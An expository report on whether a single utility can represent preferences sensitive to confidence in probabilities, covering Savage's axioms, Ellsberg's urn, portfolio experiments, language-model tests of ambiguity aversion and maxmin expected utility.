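# Whether a single utility can represent preferences that depend on confidence in probabilities

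## What the question asks about utility, probability and confidence

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Economists use the theory to model how people behave, and many philosophers take it as the standard for how a reasonable agent ought to behave. The theory is based on the idea that an agent's beliefs and values together determine its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this idea as standard but not uncontroversial.

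The dispute here is about the beliefs. A probability can rest on thousands of recorded cases or on a hunch, but it counts the same in the average either way. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) put the details of John, a 70-year-old smoker, into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got ten-year risks of 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 per cent. If John must settle on one probability, he might take the mean, 36 per cent. He would then buy insurance on the same terms as a man for whom all five calculators had shown 36. Many people think John may reasonably choose differently from that man. Whether one can still write John's preferences as a single number to be maximised depends on what one means by this, and one needs the parts of the theory first to see the possible meanings.

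### Acts, states and Savage's theorem

The framework that most of the literature uses goes back to a book of 1954 by the statistician Leonard Savage. A state is one complete way in which the things the agent is unsure about might turn out. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this with someone who wonders whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. With some invented utilities, the decision looks like this:

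| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in home town | 6 | 6 |

A prior is one probability distribution over the states. If the prior gives 0.7 to "seaworthy", the boat has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and home has 6. The boat stays ahead until the probability of seaworthiness falls to 0.6. For any act f, prior p and utility function u, the formula is

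EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), with the sum running over all states s.

Nobody can directly observe a person's prior p and utility function u, but one can observe, at least in principle, which acts she prefers to which others. A representation theorem connects the two. It consists of conditions on preferences (axioms) and a proof that an agent's preferences meet them if and only if there is some prior and some utility function for which expected utility ranks all acts exactly as the agent does. The prior and utility function therefore describe a pattern in her preferences, and she can satisfy every axiom without ever calculating expected utility.

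Savage's theorem is the most famous of these. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, Bruno de Finetti had already derived subjective probabilities from judgements about which events are likelier, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities for gambles with known odds. Savage derived both together without assuming either. He inferred probabilities from bets. If an agent would rather receive a prize if it rains tomorrow than the same prize if the train is late, she considers rain likelier. One axiom requires that this choice stay the same whatever the prize is. Another requires, roughly, that the states can be divided into events so small that changing what happens in any one of them never overturns a strict preference. This makes it possible to turn "likelier than" into exact numbers.

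The sure-thing principle is the axiom that causes the trouble. It requires that the choice between two acts not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. Suppose Ajax, Bruno and Comet are the only horses in a race. One ticket pays £10 if Ajax wins, another pays £10 if Bruno wins, and neither pays anything if Comet wins. Under the principle, an agent who prefers the Ajax ticket must still prefer it when both tickets are changed to also pay £10 if Comet wins, because the change is the same for both. In the expected utility formula, the term for Comet's victory appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

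Savage introduced the principle with a story, which *The Sure Thing Principle* (2022) quotes, about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy. The principle in the story follows from the one about common outcomes, provided his preferences are transitive. Buying only if the Republican wins is better than never buying, because the two plans differ only in the Republican states, where he prefers to buy. Buying whoever wins is better still, because it differs from that plan only in the Democratic states, where he also prefers to buy. By transitivity, buying whoever wins is better than never buying.

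The independence axiom is nearly the same idea for lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain it with a coin. Suppose tails brings a fixed prize and heads brings a prize you choose. If you prefer a week in Crete to a week in Norway, you should choose Crete as the prize for heads, whatever tails would bring and however biased the coin is. In symbols, an agent who prefers lottery P to lottery Q must also prefer αP + (1 − α)R to αQ + (1 − α)R, for every lottery R and every α strictly between 0 and 1. People violate this axiom too. The economist Maurice Allais gave examples in 1953 in which all the odds are known, so a violation of independence does not by itself show that confidence in the odds affected the choice.

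Each of these axioms looks very reasonable on its own, and their defenders take the theorem to mean that an agent without known probabilities should adopt some. Gilboa and Marinacci report an objection that Gilboa had developed earlier with Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. An agent may accept the axioms as a reason to have a prior, but they do not help him find one. If he picks one arbitrarily, it is not obvious why basing an important decision on it is more rational than admitting that he does not know. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler conclude that the axioms are less compelling than they look, and that following the theory may even be irrational.

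### The idea that a belief needs two numbers

The worry long predates Savage. In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that to express a state of belief properly "not one number but two are requisite". *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2016) takes this passage as a starting point. One of Peirce's numbers is the inferred probability, and the other depends on the amount of knowledge supporting it. In his example, beans are drawn from a bag. Two draws, one white and one black, suggest an even chance of white. So do a thousand draws of which about half are white, but only after the thousand draws could one bet on white repeatedly with any assurance.

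In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) called Peirce's second number the weight of an argument. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can therefore raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In Keynes's example, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the urn whose proportion is known.

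Keynes also argued that weight cannot be reduced to probability. He denied that a weighty estimate of one half is simply an estimate more likely to be correct, because he took a probability to be a relation between evidence and a conclusion, which can be stated just as accurately when the evidence is thin. He also distinguished weight from a narrow margin of error. New evidence may rule out the middle values of a quantity and leave the extremes, so we know more but the margin widens. His first argument relies on his logical theory of probability, which few decision theorists now share, and some later decision rules do use a second-order probability (a probability distribution over which prior is the right one) in place of weight.

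Neither Keynes nor his contemporary Frank Knight took a clear position on whether weight or confidence should affect what people do. Keynes found it plausible that we should take account of weight in deciding how to act, but he could hardly think of a clear example and was not sure the theory had much practical significance. Later in the same book, in a passage that Hill quotes, he counted weight among the things that bear on which course of action is preferable, and complained only that nobody had a principle for calculating how much it matters. Knight, an economist whom people often credit with separating risk from uncertainty, wrote that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. But Machina and Siniscalchi point to a passage a few pages later, where Knight held that for a single event there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable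 risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty.

### Where confidence counts in expected utility theory and where it drops out

For a single bet, expected utility theory agrees with Knight's second remark. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and a bet on it has utility 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The bet's expected utility is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5. The same bet also has an expected utility of 0.5 on a coin known to be fair, or on a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the expected utilities under several candidate priors gives the same result as averaging the priors first and computing expected utility once. The result therefore depends only on the mean of the candidate priors, however far apart they are.

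Gilboa and Marinacci make the same argument about an urn of 100 balls of two colours in unknown proportions. Someone with no reason to favour either colour should think 3 red balls as likely as 97, 4 as likely as 96, and so on, which makes the probability of drawing red exactly one half.

It would be wrong to conclude that the theory has no room for confidence at all. Suppose the agent sees the 0.4-or-0.6 coin land heads once. By Bayes' rule the probability that it is the 0.6 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the chance of heads on the next toss becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. For the fair coin it stays at 0.5. Suppose also that the agent may watch one toss before naming a side to bet on:

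| Coin | Chance of heads at the start | Chance of heads after seeing one head | Chance of winning if the agent watches one toss and then names a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A look at one toss is therefore worth nothing for the fair coin, 0.02 in utility for the coin with bias 0.4 or 0.6, and 0.5 for the coin with two identical faces. Learning the exact bias of the 0.4-or-0.6 coin would be worth 0.1, since the agent could then always bet on the likelier side and win 60 per cent of the time. Keynes said he could not find a principle for when to stop collecting evidence. Expected utility theory supplies one, which is to stop when the utility lost by collecting more evidence would exceed what that evidence adds to the expected utility of the best choice. The coins also differ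 in bets on several tosses. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin, 0.26 for the 0.4-or-0.6 coin, and 0.5 for the coin with two identical faces.

In the survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018), Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, grants that a Bayesian agent (one who holds a single prior and maximises expected utility) can reflect the weight of evidence in how robust her probabilities are to new observations. He then claims that this robustness is irrelevant to choice. That is true for a single bet with nothing more to learn, but too strong for an agent who can look before betting, as the table shows. Somebody in John's position, though, wants confidence to matter even when no further evidence is coming, which expected utility theory does not allow.

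### Ambiguity aversion is not risk aversion

Expected utility theory can represent risk aversion with a suitable utility function, but risk aversion is different from caution due to low confidence in the probabilities. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the number of pounds. A toss of a fair coin for £100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 for her, which is also the utility of £25. She would therefore give up the gamble, which pays £50 on average, for any sure sum above £25. Her risk aversion is the concavity of her utility function (each extra pound adds less utility than the one before).

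Suppose she can now choose whether to make the £100 bet on the fair coin or on the coin whose bias is either 0.4 or 0.6. Both bets have an expected utility of 5. Any other utility function would also rank them equally, because they have the same two prizes and the same average chance of winning. The curvature of her utility for money affects how she ranks a gamble against a sure sum, but it cannot make her prefer one of two gambles with the same prizes and probabilities.

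The 0.4-or-0.6 coin is still a case of risk, because somebody has told the agent that the two biases are equally likely. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, and it would arise here if nothing in the agent's information fixed that even chance. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who introduced the term in 1961, described it informally in terms of the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of one's information. Ambiguity aversion is a preference, which no single prior can explain, for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. Somebody who avoids the unknown urn only when betting on white may just suspect that it holds few white balls. But a person who prefers the known urn whichever colour she has to bet on is ambiguity averse, since no prior can make both colours less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one.

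### Three claims about a single utility

"A single scalar utility represents these preferences" can mean three things, which differ a lot in strength. The report tests each of them on later cases, from Ellsberg's urn to AI systems with decision rules of this kind built in.

The weakest claim is that a ranking index exists. This is a function V that assigns each act a number so that the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when V(f) is at least V(g). With a finite list of acts, this requires only that the agent can compare every pair and that her preferences are transitive, since one can then number the acts from worst to best. The numbers represent only the order, so if they are all positive, their squares represent the same preferences.

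The claim that an expected-utility representation exists is much stronger, because it requires some ranking index to also be the average utility of outcomes under one prior. A gambler who looks only at the biggest prize on a ticket is indifferent between a ticket that wins on heads, one that wins on tails and one that wins either way. The biggest prize is a ranking index for her preferences. But an expected-utility representation would need a single prior that gives heads probability 1 and tails probability 1, which is impossible. Savage's theorem and the sure-thing principle concern this stronger claim.

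The remaining claim is about agents that act repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from numerical feedback, the usual aim is to find a reward for each step such that the agent ranks its plans by their expected total reward. Such rewards do not always exist, even for an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose a traveller has Monday and Tuesday to spend in Rome or Naples, and she values a trip to both cities at 1 and a trip to only one at 0. No daily rewards for being in a city add up to these values. Between them, the two mixed trips include a Monday and a Tuesday in each city, as do the two single-city trips, so both pairs would need the same total reward. But the mixed trips have a total value of 2 and the single-city trips 0. Rewards can match her values if Tuesday's reward may depend on where she spent Monday. If rewards may depend on the whole history,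 the reward at the last step of any finite history can equal the history's entire utility, with no reward before it, and the claim about rewards then adds nothing to the claim about expected utility. Anybody who claims that a reward exists therefore has to specify how much of the past it may depend on.

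## Ellsberg's urn and the choices of people and language models

Most work on ambiguity aversion starts from an example in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are each black or yellow, in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball, and you may bet on its colour. The four bets below pay the same prize and differ only in which colours win. Winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0.

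| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red-or-Yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black-or-Yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asked whether people would rather bet on Red or Black, and whether they would rather bet on Red-or-Yellow or Black-or-Yellow. He expected them to prefer Red to Black but Black-or-Yellow to Red-or-Yellow, and Machina and Siniscalchi report that experiments have confirmed this as the typical pattern. The usual explanation is that people like to know their chances. They tend to avoid betting on Black even though the midpoint of its possible chances is one third and nothing about the urn suggests that there are fewer black balls than yellow ones.

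Ellsberg also described a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. William Fellner independently discovered this version and ran early experiments on it, and Machina and Siniscalchi think he has received too little credit for this work.

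### Why no prior fits the pattern

Suppose somebody has the common preferences, and suppose that she maximises expected utility under some prior. Call the probabilities it gives to the three colours r, b and y. The proof that this is impossible takes three steps:

1. Red has an expected utility of r, and Black has an expected utility of b. She prefers Red, so r > b.
2. Red-or-Yellow has an expected utility of r + y, and Black-or-Yellow has b + y. She prefers Black-or-Yellow, so b + y > r + y.
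3. Subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't assume that a third of the balls are red, so it holds even if she doubts the count. It also holds whatever her attitude to risk. If winning has utility w and losing has a lower utility l, a probability p of winning gives an expected utility of l + p(w − l), so the inequalities keep their direction. Suspecting that the experimenter put in few black balls wouldn't explain her choices either, because it would give her a reason to take Red over Black but also to take Red-or-Yellow over Black-or-Yellow. If she considers all 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow equally likely, her average probability of black is exactly one third, which would make her indifferent in both choices.

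The sure-thing principle fails in step 3. Red and Black both pay nothing on a yellow ball, while Red-or-Yellow and Black-or-Yellow both pay the prize on it. The two choices are otherwise identical, so the principle requires anyone who prefers Red to Black to prefer Red-or-Yellow to Black-or-Yellow as well. The yellow ball cancels when y is subtracted, as Comet's victory did in the horse race.

A defender of the principle can argue as follows. If the ball is yellow, the choice between Red-or-Yellow and Black-or-Yellow makes no difference, because both bets win the prize. If it is not yellow, the choice is the same as the one between Red and Black. So there seems to be no possible draw in which the prize on yellow could be a reason to change one's mind.

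People who keep the common preferences can answer that they are choosing before the draw, when the prize on yellow changes how much they know about each bet. Adding it to Black gives a known two-thirds chance of winning, while adding it to Red replaces a known chance with one that could be anything from one third to certainty. The disagreement is about whether it is reasonable to care how well one knows a bet's overall chance of winning, given that only one ball will be drawn and this knowledge will not affect the payment. The proof shows that someone who does care about this cannot also be maximising expected utility under a prior, but it does not settle whether caring about it is reasonable.

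Ellsberg's pattern is also incompatible with probabilistic sophistication, a weaker condition than expected utility. An agent is probabilistically sophisticated if she assigns a probability to every event and cares only about the resulting distribution over prizes, however she evaluates it. Such an agent can violate the independence axiom, as some people do in Allais's examples, where they know all the odds, but a single prior still describes her beliefs. When there is just one prize, she prefers the higher probability of winning, and the proof assumes nothing more about her preferences.

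### Whether a bet's value needs a second number

This example may also seem to show that a single number cannot represent a bet's value. Red and Black seem to have the same average chance of winning and pay the same prize, yet people prefer Red. The argument is that people must therefore also care how confident they can be in that average, and that a single number cannot represent a value that depends on both.

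The last step does not follow. People who look for a flat care about both the rent and the distance to work, and they can still rank the flats in one list if they are willing to trade rent against distance. Two features can go into one number. Whether they do depends on the structure of the preferences, and four conditions are enough:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two acts.
- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers f to g and g to h, she weakly prefers f to h.
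- Monotonicity: she weakly prefers an act that gives at least as much utility in every state, and strictly prefers one that gives more in every state.
- Continuity: her preferences do not jump. If she weakly prefers every act in a sequence to g, and the outcomes of those acts approach the outcomes of f, then she weakly prefers f to g, and the same holds with the preferences reversed.

Let f be any act whose outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1, and suppose that for every t from 0 to 1 there is a sure outcome of utility t, as there is if the outcomes are sums of money. By monotonicity, she weakly prefers f to the sure outcome at t = 0 and weakly prefers the sure outcome to f at t = 1. By completeness, she can compare the two at every t, so as t rises from 0 to 1 she must switch from f to the sure outcome at some point. By continuity, she is indifferent at that point. This value of t, written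 c(f), is the certainty equivalent of f, the sure utility that she considers exactly as good as f. Monotonicity guarantees that there is only one.

A person's certainty equivalents rank her options by preference. If c(f) is 0.4 and c(g) is 0.3, she is indifferent between f and a sure 0.4, prefers a sure 0.4 to a sure 0.3, and is indifferent between a sure 0.3 and g. By transitivity, she prefers f to g. The argument doesn't assume a prior or the sure-thing principle, so it applies to people with Ellsberg's preferences as long as they satisfy the four conditions.

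An example shows that they can. Write R, B and Y for the utilities that an act gives on a red, black and yellow ball, and let

V = (5 × R + 6 × the lower of B and Y + 4 × the higher of B and Y) / 15.

This gives 5/15 for Red, 4/15 for Black, 9/15 for Red-or-Yellow and 10/15 for Black-or-Yellow, so the bets are ranked in the common pattern. The formula gives t for a sure outcome of utility t, so V is also the certainty equivalent. The formula is a case of alpha-maxmin, which mixes the worst and the best expected utility over a set of priors.

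Under V, adding the prize on yellow raises the value of Red by 4/15 but the value of Black by 6/15. In an expected-utility representation, it would have to raise both by the same amount, the probability of yellow. V still gives each act an expected utility, but no single prior works for every act. For an act that pays more on black than on yellow, the probability of black is 4/15 and that of yellow is 6/15. For an act that pays more on yellow, these two probabilities are swapped.

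The argument for a second number does work for some agents, such as someone who always prefers the higher average chance of winning and uses confidence only to break ties. She prefers any known chance of one third or more to Black, and she prefers Black to any known chance below one third. Her preferences therefore jump at one third, and no known chance is exactly as good as Black. If the available bets include a known and an unknown version of every average chance between 0 and 1, she has no ranking index. Each average chance would need its own gap on the number line, between the value of the unknown version and the value of the known one, and these gaps could not overlap. Each gap would then contain a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more average chances between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. Such an agent cares very little about confidence, though, since she would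 give up any amount of it for the smallest improvement in the average. Someone who trades one against the other gradually does not have this problem.

The index loses information about why a bet has its value. V gives 4/15 to Black and would give the same to a bet with a known chance of 4/15, so V alone is not enough to describe what the agent believes about the two bets.

Experimenters can try to measure certainty equivalents directly by asking people how much they would pay for a bet. In *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026) released 4,486 such decisions from laboratory and online sessions. Participants named the largest stake they would put up for a bet on an urn, and in some tasks they also chose the winning colour. Because a higher stake improved a participant's chance of getting to play,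 Kratochvíl and colleagues treat the stakes only as proxies for what the bets were worth to participants. They published the data for others to analyse and did not test for ambiguity aversion themselves.

### Portfolio choices with known and unknown odds

A choice between Red and Black shows which bet someone prefers, but not how strongly, or whether their other choices fit any theory. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) used data from a richer task, which David Ahn and three co-authors had published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid one token per unit in only one of three possible states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, and that the probabilities of the other two added up to two thirds, but not how they were split. This matches the information people have about Ellsberg's urn, so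 we can call the states red, black and yellow, although the experiment did not. Every subject made 50 such choices at prices that varied at random, and the experimenters paid out one of the 50. Dembo and colleagues compared these subjects with another 168 who had done the same task knowing that all three states had a probability of one third.

An ambiguity-averse subject can protect herself in this task by buying equal amounts of the black and yellow assets, so that her payment does not depend on the unknown split. Dembo and colleagues show that a weaker tendency in this direction can already reproduce Ellsberg's paradox. With invented numbers, suppose a subject has 110 to spend and makes these two purchases:

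| | Price of black, red, yellow | Units bought of black, red, yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier purchase | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 30, 10 |
| Later purchase | 3, 2, 1 | 10, 30, 20 |

In the earlier purchase she bought more red than black even though red cost twice as much. She could have swapped the two quantities and saved 10. If she thought black at least as likely as red, the swap would have been at least as good and would have left her money to spend, so she must think black less likely than red. By the same reasoning, the later purchase shows that she thinks yellow less likely than red. But red has a probability of one third, and black and yellow together have a probability of two thirds, so they cannot both be less likely than red, and no prior fits both purchases. A utility function over whole portfolios does fit, because when she bought each portfolio she could not afford the other, which would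 have cost 130. Her purchases are an observable example of the earlier result about ranking indices.

Real subjects are not perfectly consistent with any theory over 50 choices, so Dembo and colleagues measured how close they came. For each subject and each theory, they calculated the smallest percentage cut to all her budgets that would make her choices fit the theory. The score is the fraction of the budgets left after the cut, so a score of 0.95 means that she wasted at most 5 per cent of her money by the theory's standards. They assumed no particular shape for the utility function.

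The scores for expected utility had about the same distribution whether or not the subjects knew the odds, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.23). If unknown odds made people much less consistent with expected utility, the test should have found a difference, though the result does not prove that the groups are equal. Giving each subject a different prior did not improve the scores much. The best single prior treated all three states as roughly equally likely.

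The theories that allow for more than expected utility did better. They include alpha-maxmin and probabilistic sophistication, under which choices must fit one prior but need not follow the expected utility formula. Dembo and colleagues also computed a ceiling for all models with a set of priors. To reach it, a subject only has to respect the known odds and treat the two unknown states alike. The table gives the percentage of the 154 subjects who scored above each threshold.

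| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Alpha-maxmin | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Whichever of these two alternatives fits the subject better | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Ceiling for multiple-prior models | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

Probabilistic sophistication has a single prior and cannot produce Ellsberg's pattern, so part of the rise from 28.6 to 50.0 per cent comes from subjects who depart from expected utility for reasons other than ambiguity aversion. The rise therefore does not measure the share of people who are ambiguity averse. Alpha-maxmin was the better fit for 42.9 per cent of subjects and probabilistic sophistication for 44.8 per cent, with ties for the rest.

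A different problem with the ceiling of 68.2 per cent is that looser requirements are easier to meet. Dembo and colleagues addressed this with simulated subjects who chose at random but came equally close to fitting one prior. Allowing several priors improved the real subjects' scores more than the simulated ones', so at least some of the improvement reflects a pattern in how people chose. However, they computed the ceiling only for the group that faced unknown odds. Computing it for the 168 subjects who knew all the odds would be a more direct check, because ambiguity could not explain any improvement there.

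Individual subjects differed a lot. One nearly always bought equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds, and scored 0.66 for expected utility, 0.85 for alpha-maxmin and 0.93 for the ceiling. Another spent the same amount on each asset, as someone with a logarithmic utility function would, and scored 0.99 for expected utility.

### Whether most people are ambiguity averse

These results are evidence against the claim that most people are strongly ambiguity averse. In alpha-maxmin, a weight of one half on the worst case gives expected utility in this task, and larger weights mean more aversion. The best-fitting weight was just above one half for the typical subject and below 0.65 for nearly all subjects. The 42.9 per cent whose choices alpha-maxmin fitted better may include some who preferred the unknown odds, since alpha-maxmin also allows that preference. Ahn and his co-authors, who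 fitted specific utility functions to the same data, could not reject expected utility for a majority of the subjects.

But the results do not contradict the urn experiments, because even a very weak aversion to unknown odds is enough to produce Ellsberg's pattern. In the urn, the known and unknown bets have the same average chance of winning. Somebody with a weight of 0.51 values Black at 0.327 and Red at 0.333, so she will take Red. She will also take Black-or-Yellow, just like somebody with a weight of 0.6. But she would switch to Black if its prize were worth about 2 per cent more to her, while the other person would need 25 per cent more. It can therefore be true both that most people choose Ellsberg's pattern and that most would give up very little to avoid unknown odds, and how much they would give up is what matters for decisions about insurance or investment.

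The way experimenters pay people can also distort the urn results. Suppose a subject answers both of Ellsberg's questions and a coin then decides which answer counts. If she chose Red and Black-or-Yellow, her overall chance of winning is the average of one third and two thirds, which is one half. If she chose Black and Red-or-Yellow, it is the average of b (the unknown chance of drawing black) and 1 − b, which is also one half. The coin removes the ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse subject who notices this has no reason to choose the common pattern. Dembo and colleagues report that a 2022 experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li found that random payment roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion. They argue that their own task is less vulnerable because subjects would have to coordinate 50 choices without knowing the prices in advance.

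Only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices that exactly fit some continuous and increasing utility function, which further complicates the claim that a ranking index exists. The rest violated completeness or transitivity somewhere. The violations were mostly small, and shrinking the median subject's budgets by 3.6 per cent was enough to make her choices fit. The corresponding figure for the subjects who knew all the odds was 3.2 per cent. People therefore have only an approximate ranking index, but not knowing the odds does not seem to be the reason it is inexact.

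### Language models and the known urn

In several recent papers, researchers put questions of this kind to language models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did so most directly in *Sparks of Rationality*, using a variant of Ellsberg's two urns. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, models from the Llama 3.1 family, and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion parameters. One of their prompts offers an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and another with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Either urn pays $30 if the ball drawn is red and nothing otherwise, and the model must choose one. They varied the prize and the wording and randomized the order of the urns.

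Tak and colleagues report that most of the models chose the known urn nearly 100 per cent of the time, far above typical human levels. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3 mostly picked an urn by its position in the prompt, so its seemingly neutral answers do not show an attitude to ambiguity. The larger Qwen3 model's answers were erratic and varied a lot depending on whether it reasoned in text first. Attempts to induce sadness had mixed effects. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a prompt to act sad slightly increased the preference for the known urn, while a direct change to the model's internal activations reduced it.

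A model that chooses the known urn when red pays could still be using a single prior. Under expected utility theory, an agent who gives red a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn should choose the known urn 100 per cent of the time when red pays, whatever the prize. To rule out every prior, the agent must also prefer the known urn when black pays, since red and black cannot both have a probability below one half. As Tak and colleagues describe their task, only red pays, so they did not test this.

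The name of the colour could influence the models' answers, since the instruction-tuned Olmo3 model responded to something as irrelevant as the order of the options. Nothing in the prompt favours red over black, so the models might well answer the same way if black paid, and this would be easy to test.

A model that always chooses the known urn, whichever colour pays, might still be maximising expected utility. If it gives each colour a probability of exactly one half, it is indifferent between the urns, and expected utility theory allows it to break the tie in favour of the known urn every time. Making the unknown urn's prize slightly larger, say $31 against $30, removes the tie. If an agent values the extra dollar and still chooses the known urn for both colours, no prior fits its choices.

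The comparison with humans is also of limited use because the rates measure different things. In a human experiment, the rate is usually the share of people who choose the known urn. For each model, it is the share of prompts on which the model chooses that urn. Tak and colleagues generated the answers without random sampling, so even a very slight preference could lead a model to choose the known urn every time. The rate therefore shows how regularly a model chooses the known urn, but it is weak evidence of how much the model would give up to do so.

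In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices among gambles on Ellsberg-style urns and estimated how closely their choices followed expected utility. He assumed that a model picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(s × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility. If s is zero, the model chooses at random, and as s grows, it more reliably chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner leaves ambiguity aversion aside because a method that assumes the model has some prior is unsuited to testing for it. If a model did have Ellsberg's preferences, no prior could account for all of its choices, and some of them would look like random error.

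In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put questions to older models of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, using a literature they trace back to Ellsberg and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus agreed with the majority of humans on four questions out of six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational. Because these counts combine several biases, we can't tell from them how often a model preferred known odds, or whether it did so for both colours. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may partly explain why larger models answer more like people.

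## Judging each option by its worst plausible probability

Somebody who prefers Red to Black, and Black-or-Yellow to Red-or-Yellow, acts as though the unknown mixture will turn out badly for whichever bet she takes. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a decision rule of this kind its standard form. The agent has a utility function u and a set of priors C, which contains several probability distributions and puts no weights on them. For each act f, she calculates the expected utility under every prior in the set and keeps the lowest result:

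V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

She then chooses the act with the highest V, so the rule is called maxmin expected utility. If C contains only one prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of 1/3. Black has some probability q between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − q. Suppose C contains a prior for every such q.

| Bet | Expected utility at q | Worst q | V |
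|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Black | q | 0 | 0 |
| Red-or-Yellow | 1 − q | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black-or-Yellow | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

The agent therefore has Ellsberg's preferences. She judges Black by a prior with no black balls and Red-or-Yellow by a prior with no yellow ones, so the probability of yellow differs between the two comparisons and does not cancel. V ranks the bets, but it is not an expected-utility representation.

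In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule for judging options by their worst case. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued for maxmin expected utility in 1982, and Gilboa and Schmeidler added a representation theorem for it in 1989.

### What the axioms require

In their framework, the outcome of an act in each state may itself be a lottery with known odds, so two acts can be mixed by tossing a coin to decide which one pays. Suppose a fair coin decides between Black and Yellow, a bet on yellow alone. If the ball is black or yellow, the agent wins with probability ½, and if it is red she loses. The expected utility is ½ × q + ½ × (2/3 − q) = 1/3, whatever q is. The toss is therefore worth 1/3 to her, although each bet alone is worth 0. A lower q reduces the chance that Black wins and raises the chance that Yellow wins by the same amount, so the coin removes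 the ambiguity.

This violates the independence axiom. The agent is indifferent between Black and Yellow, so the axiom requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with Yellow. But Yellow mixed with itself is still Yellow, which is worth 0, while Black mixed with Yellow is worth 1/3 because Yellow hedges Black.

Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replace independence with two weaker axioms. One is certainty-independence, which applies independence only when the act mixed in is constant, giving the same lottery in every state. If she prefers f to g, she must also prefer f mixed with a constant act to g mixed with that act in the same proportion. Mixing in a constant act provides no hedge, so the exception for hedging does not apply.

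The axiom is still restrictive. Suppose an agent finds a bet exactly as good as a sure utility of 0.2. Halving the utility of every payoff must then reduce the bet's value to her to 0.1, and adding 0.5 to the utility of every original payoff must raise it to 0.7. An agent who worries about unknown odds only when the stakes are high, or who worries less about them as she gets richer, can violate the axiom even if her utility function is correct.

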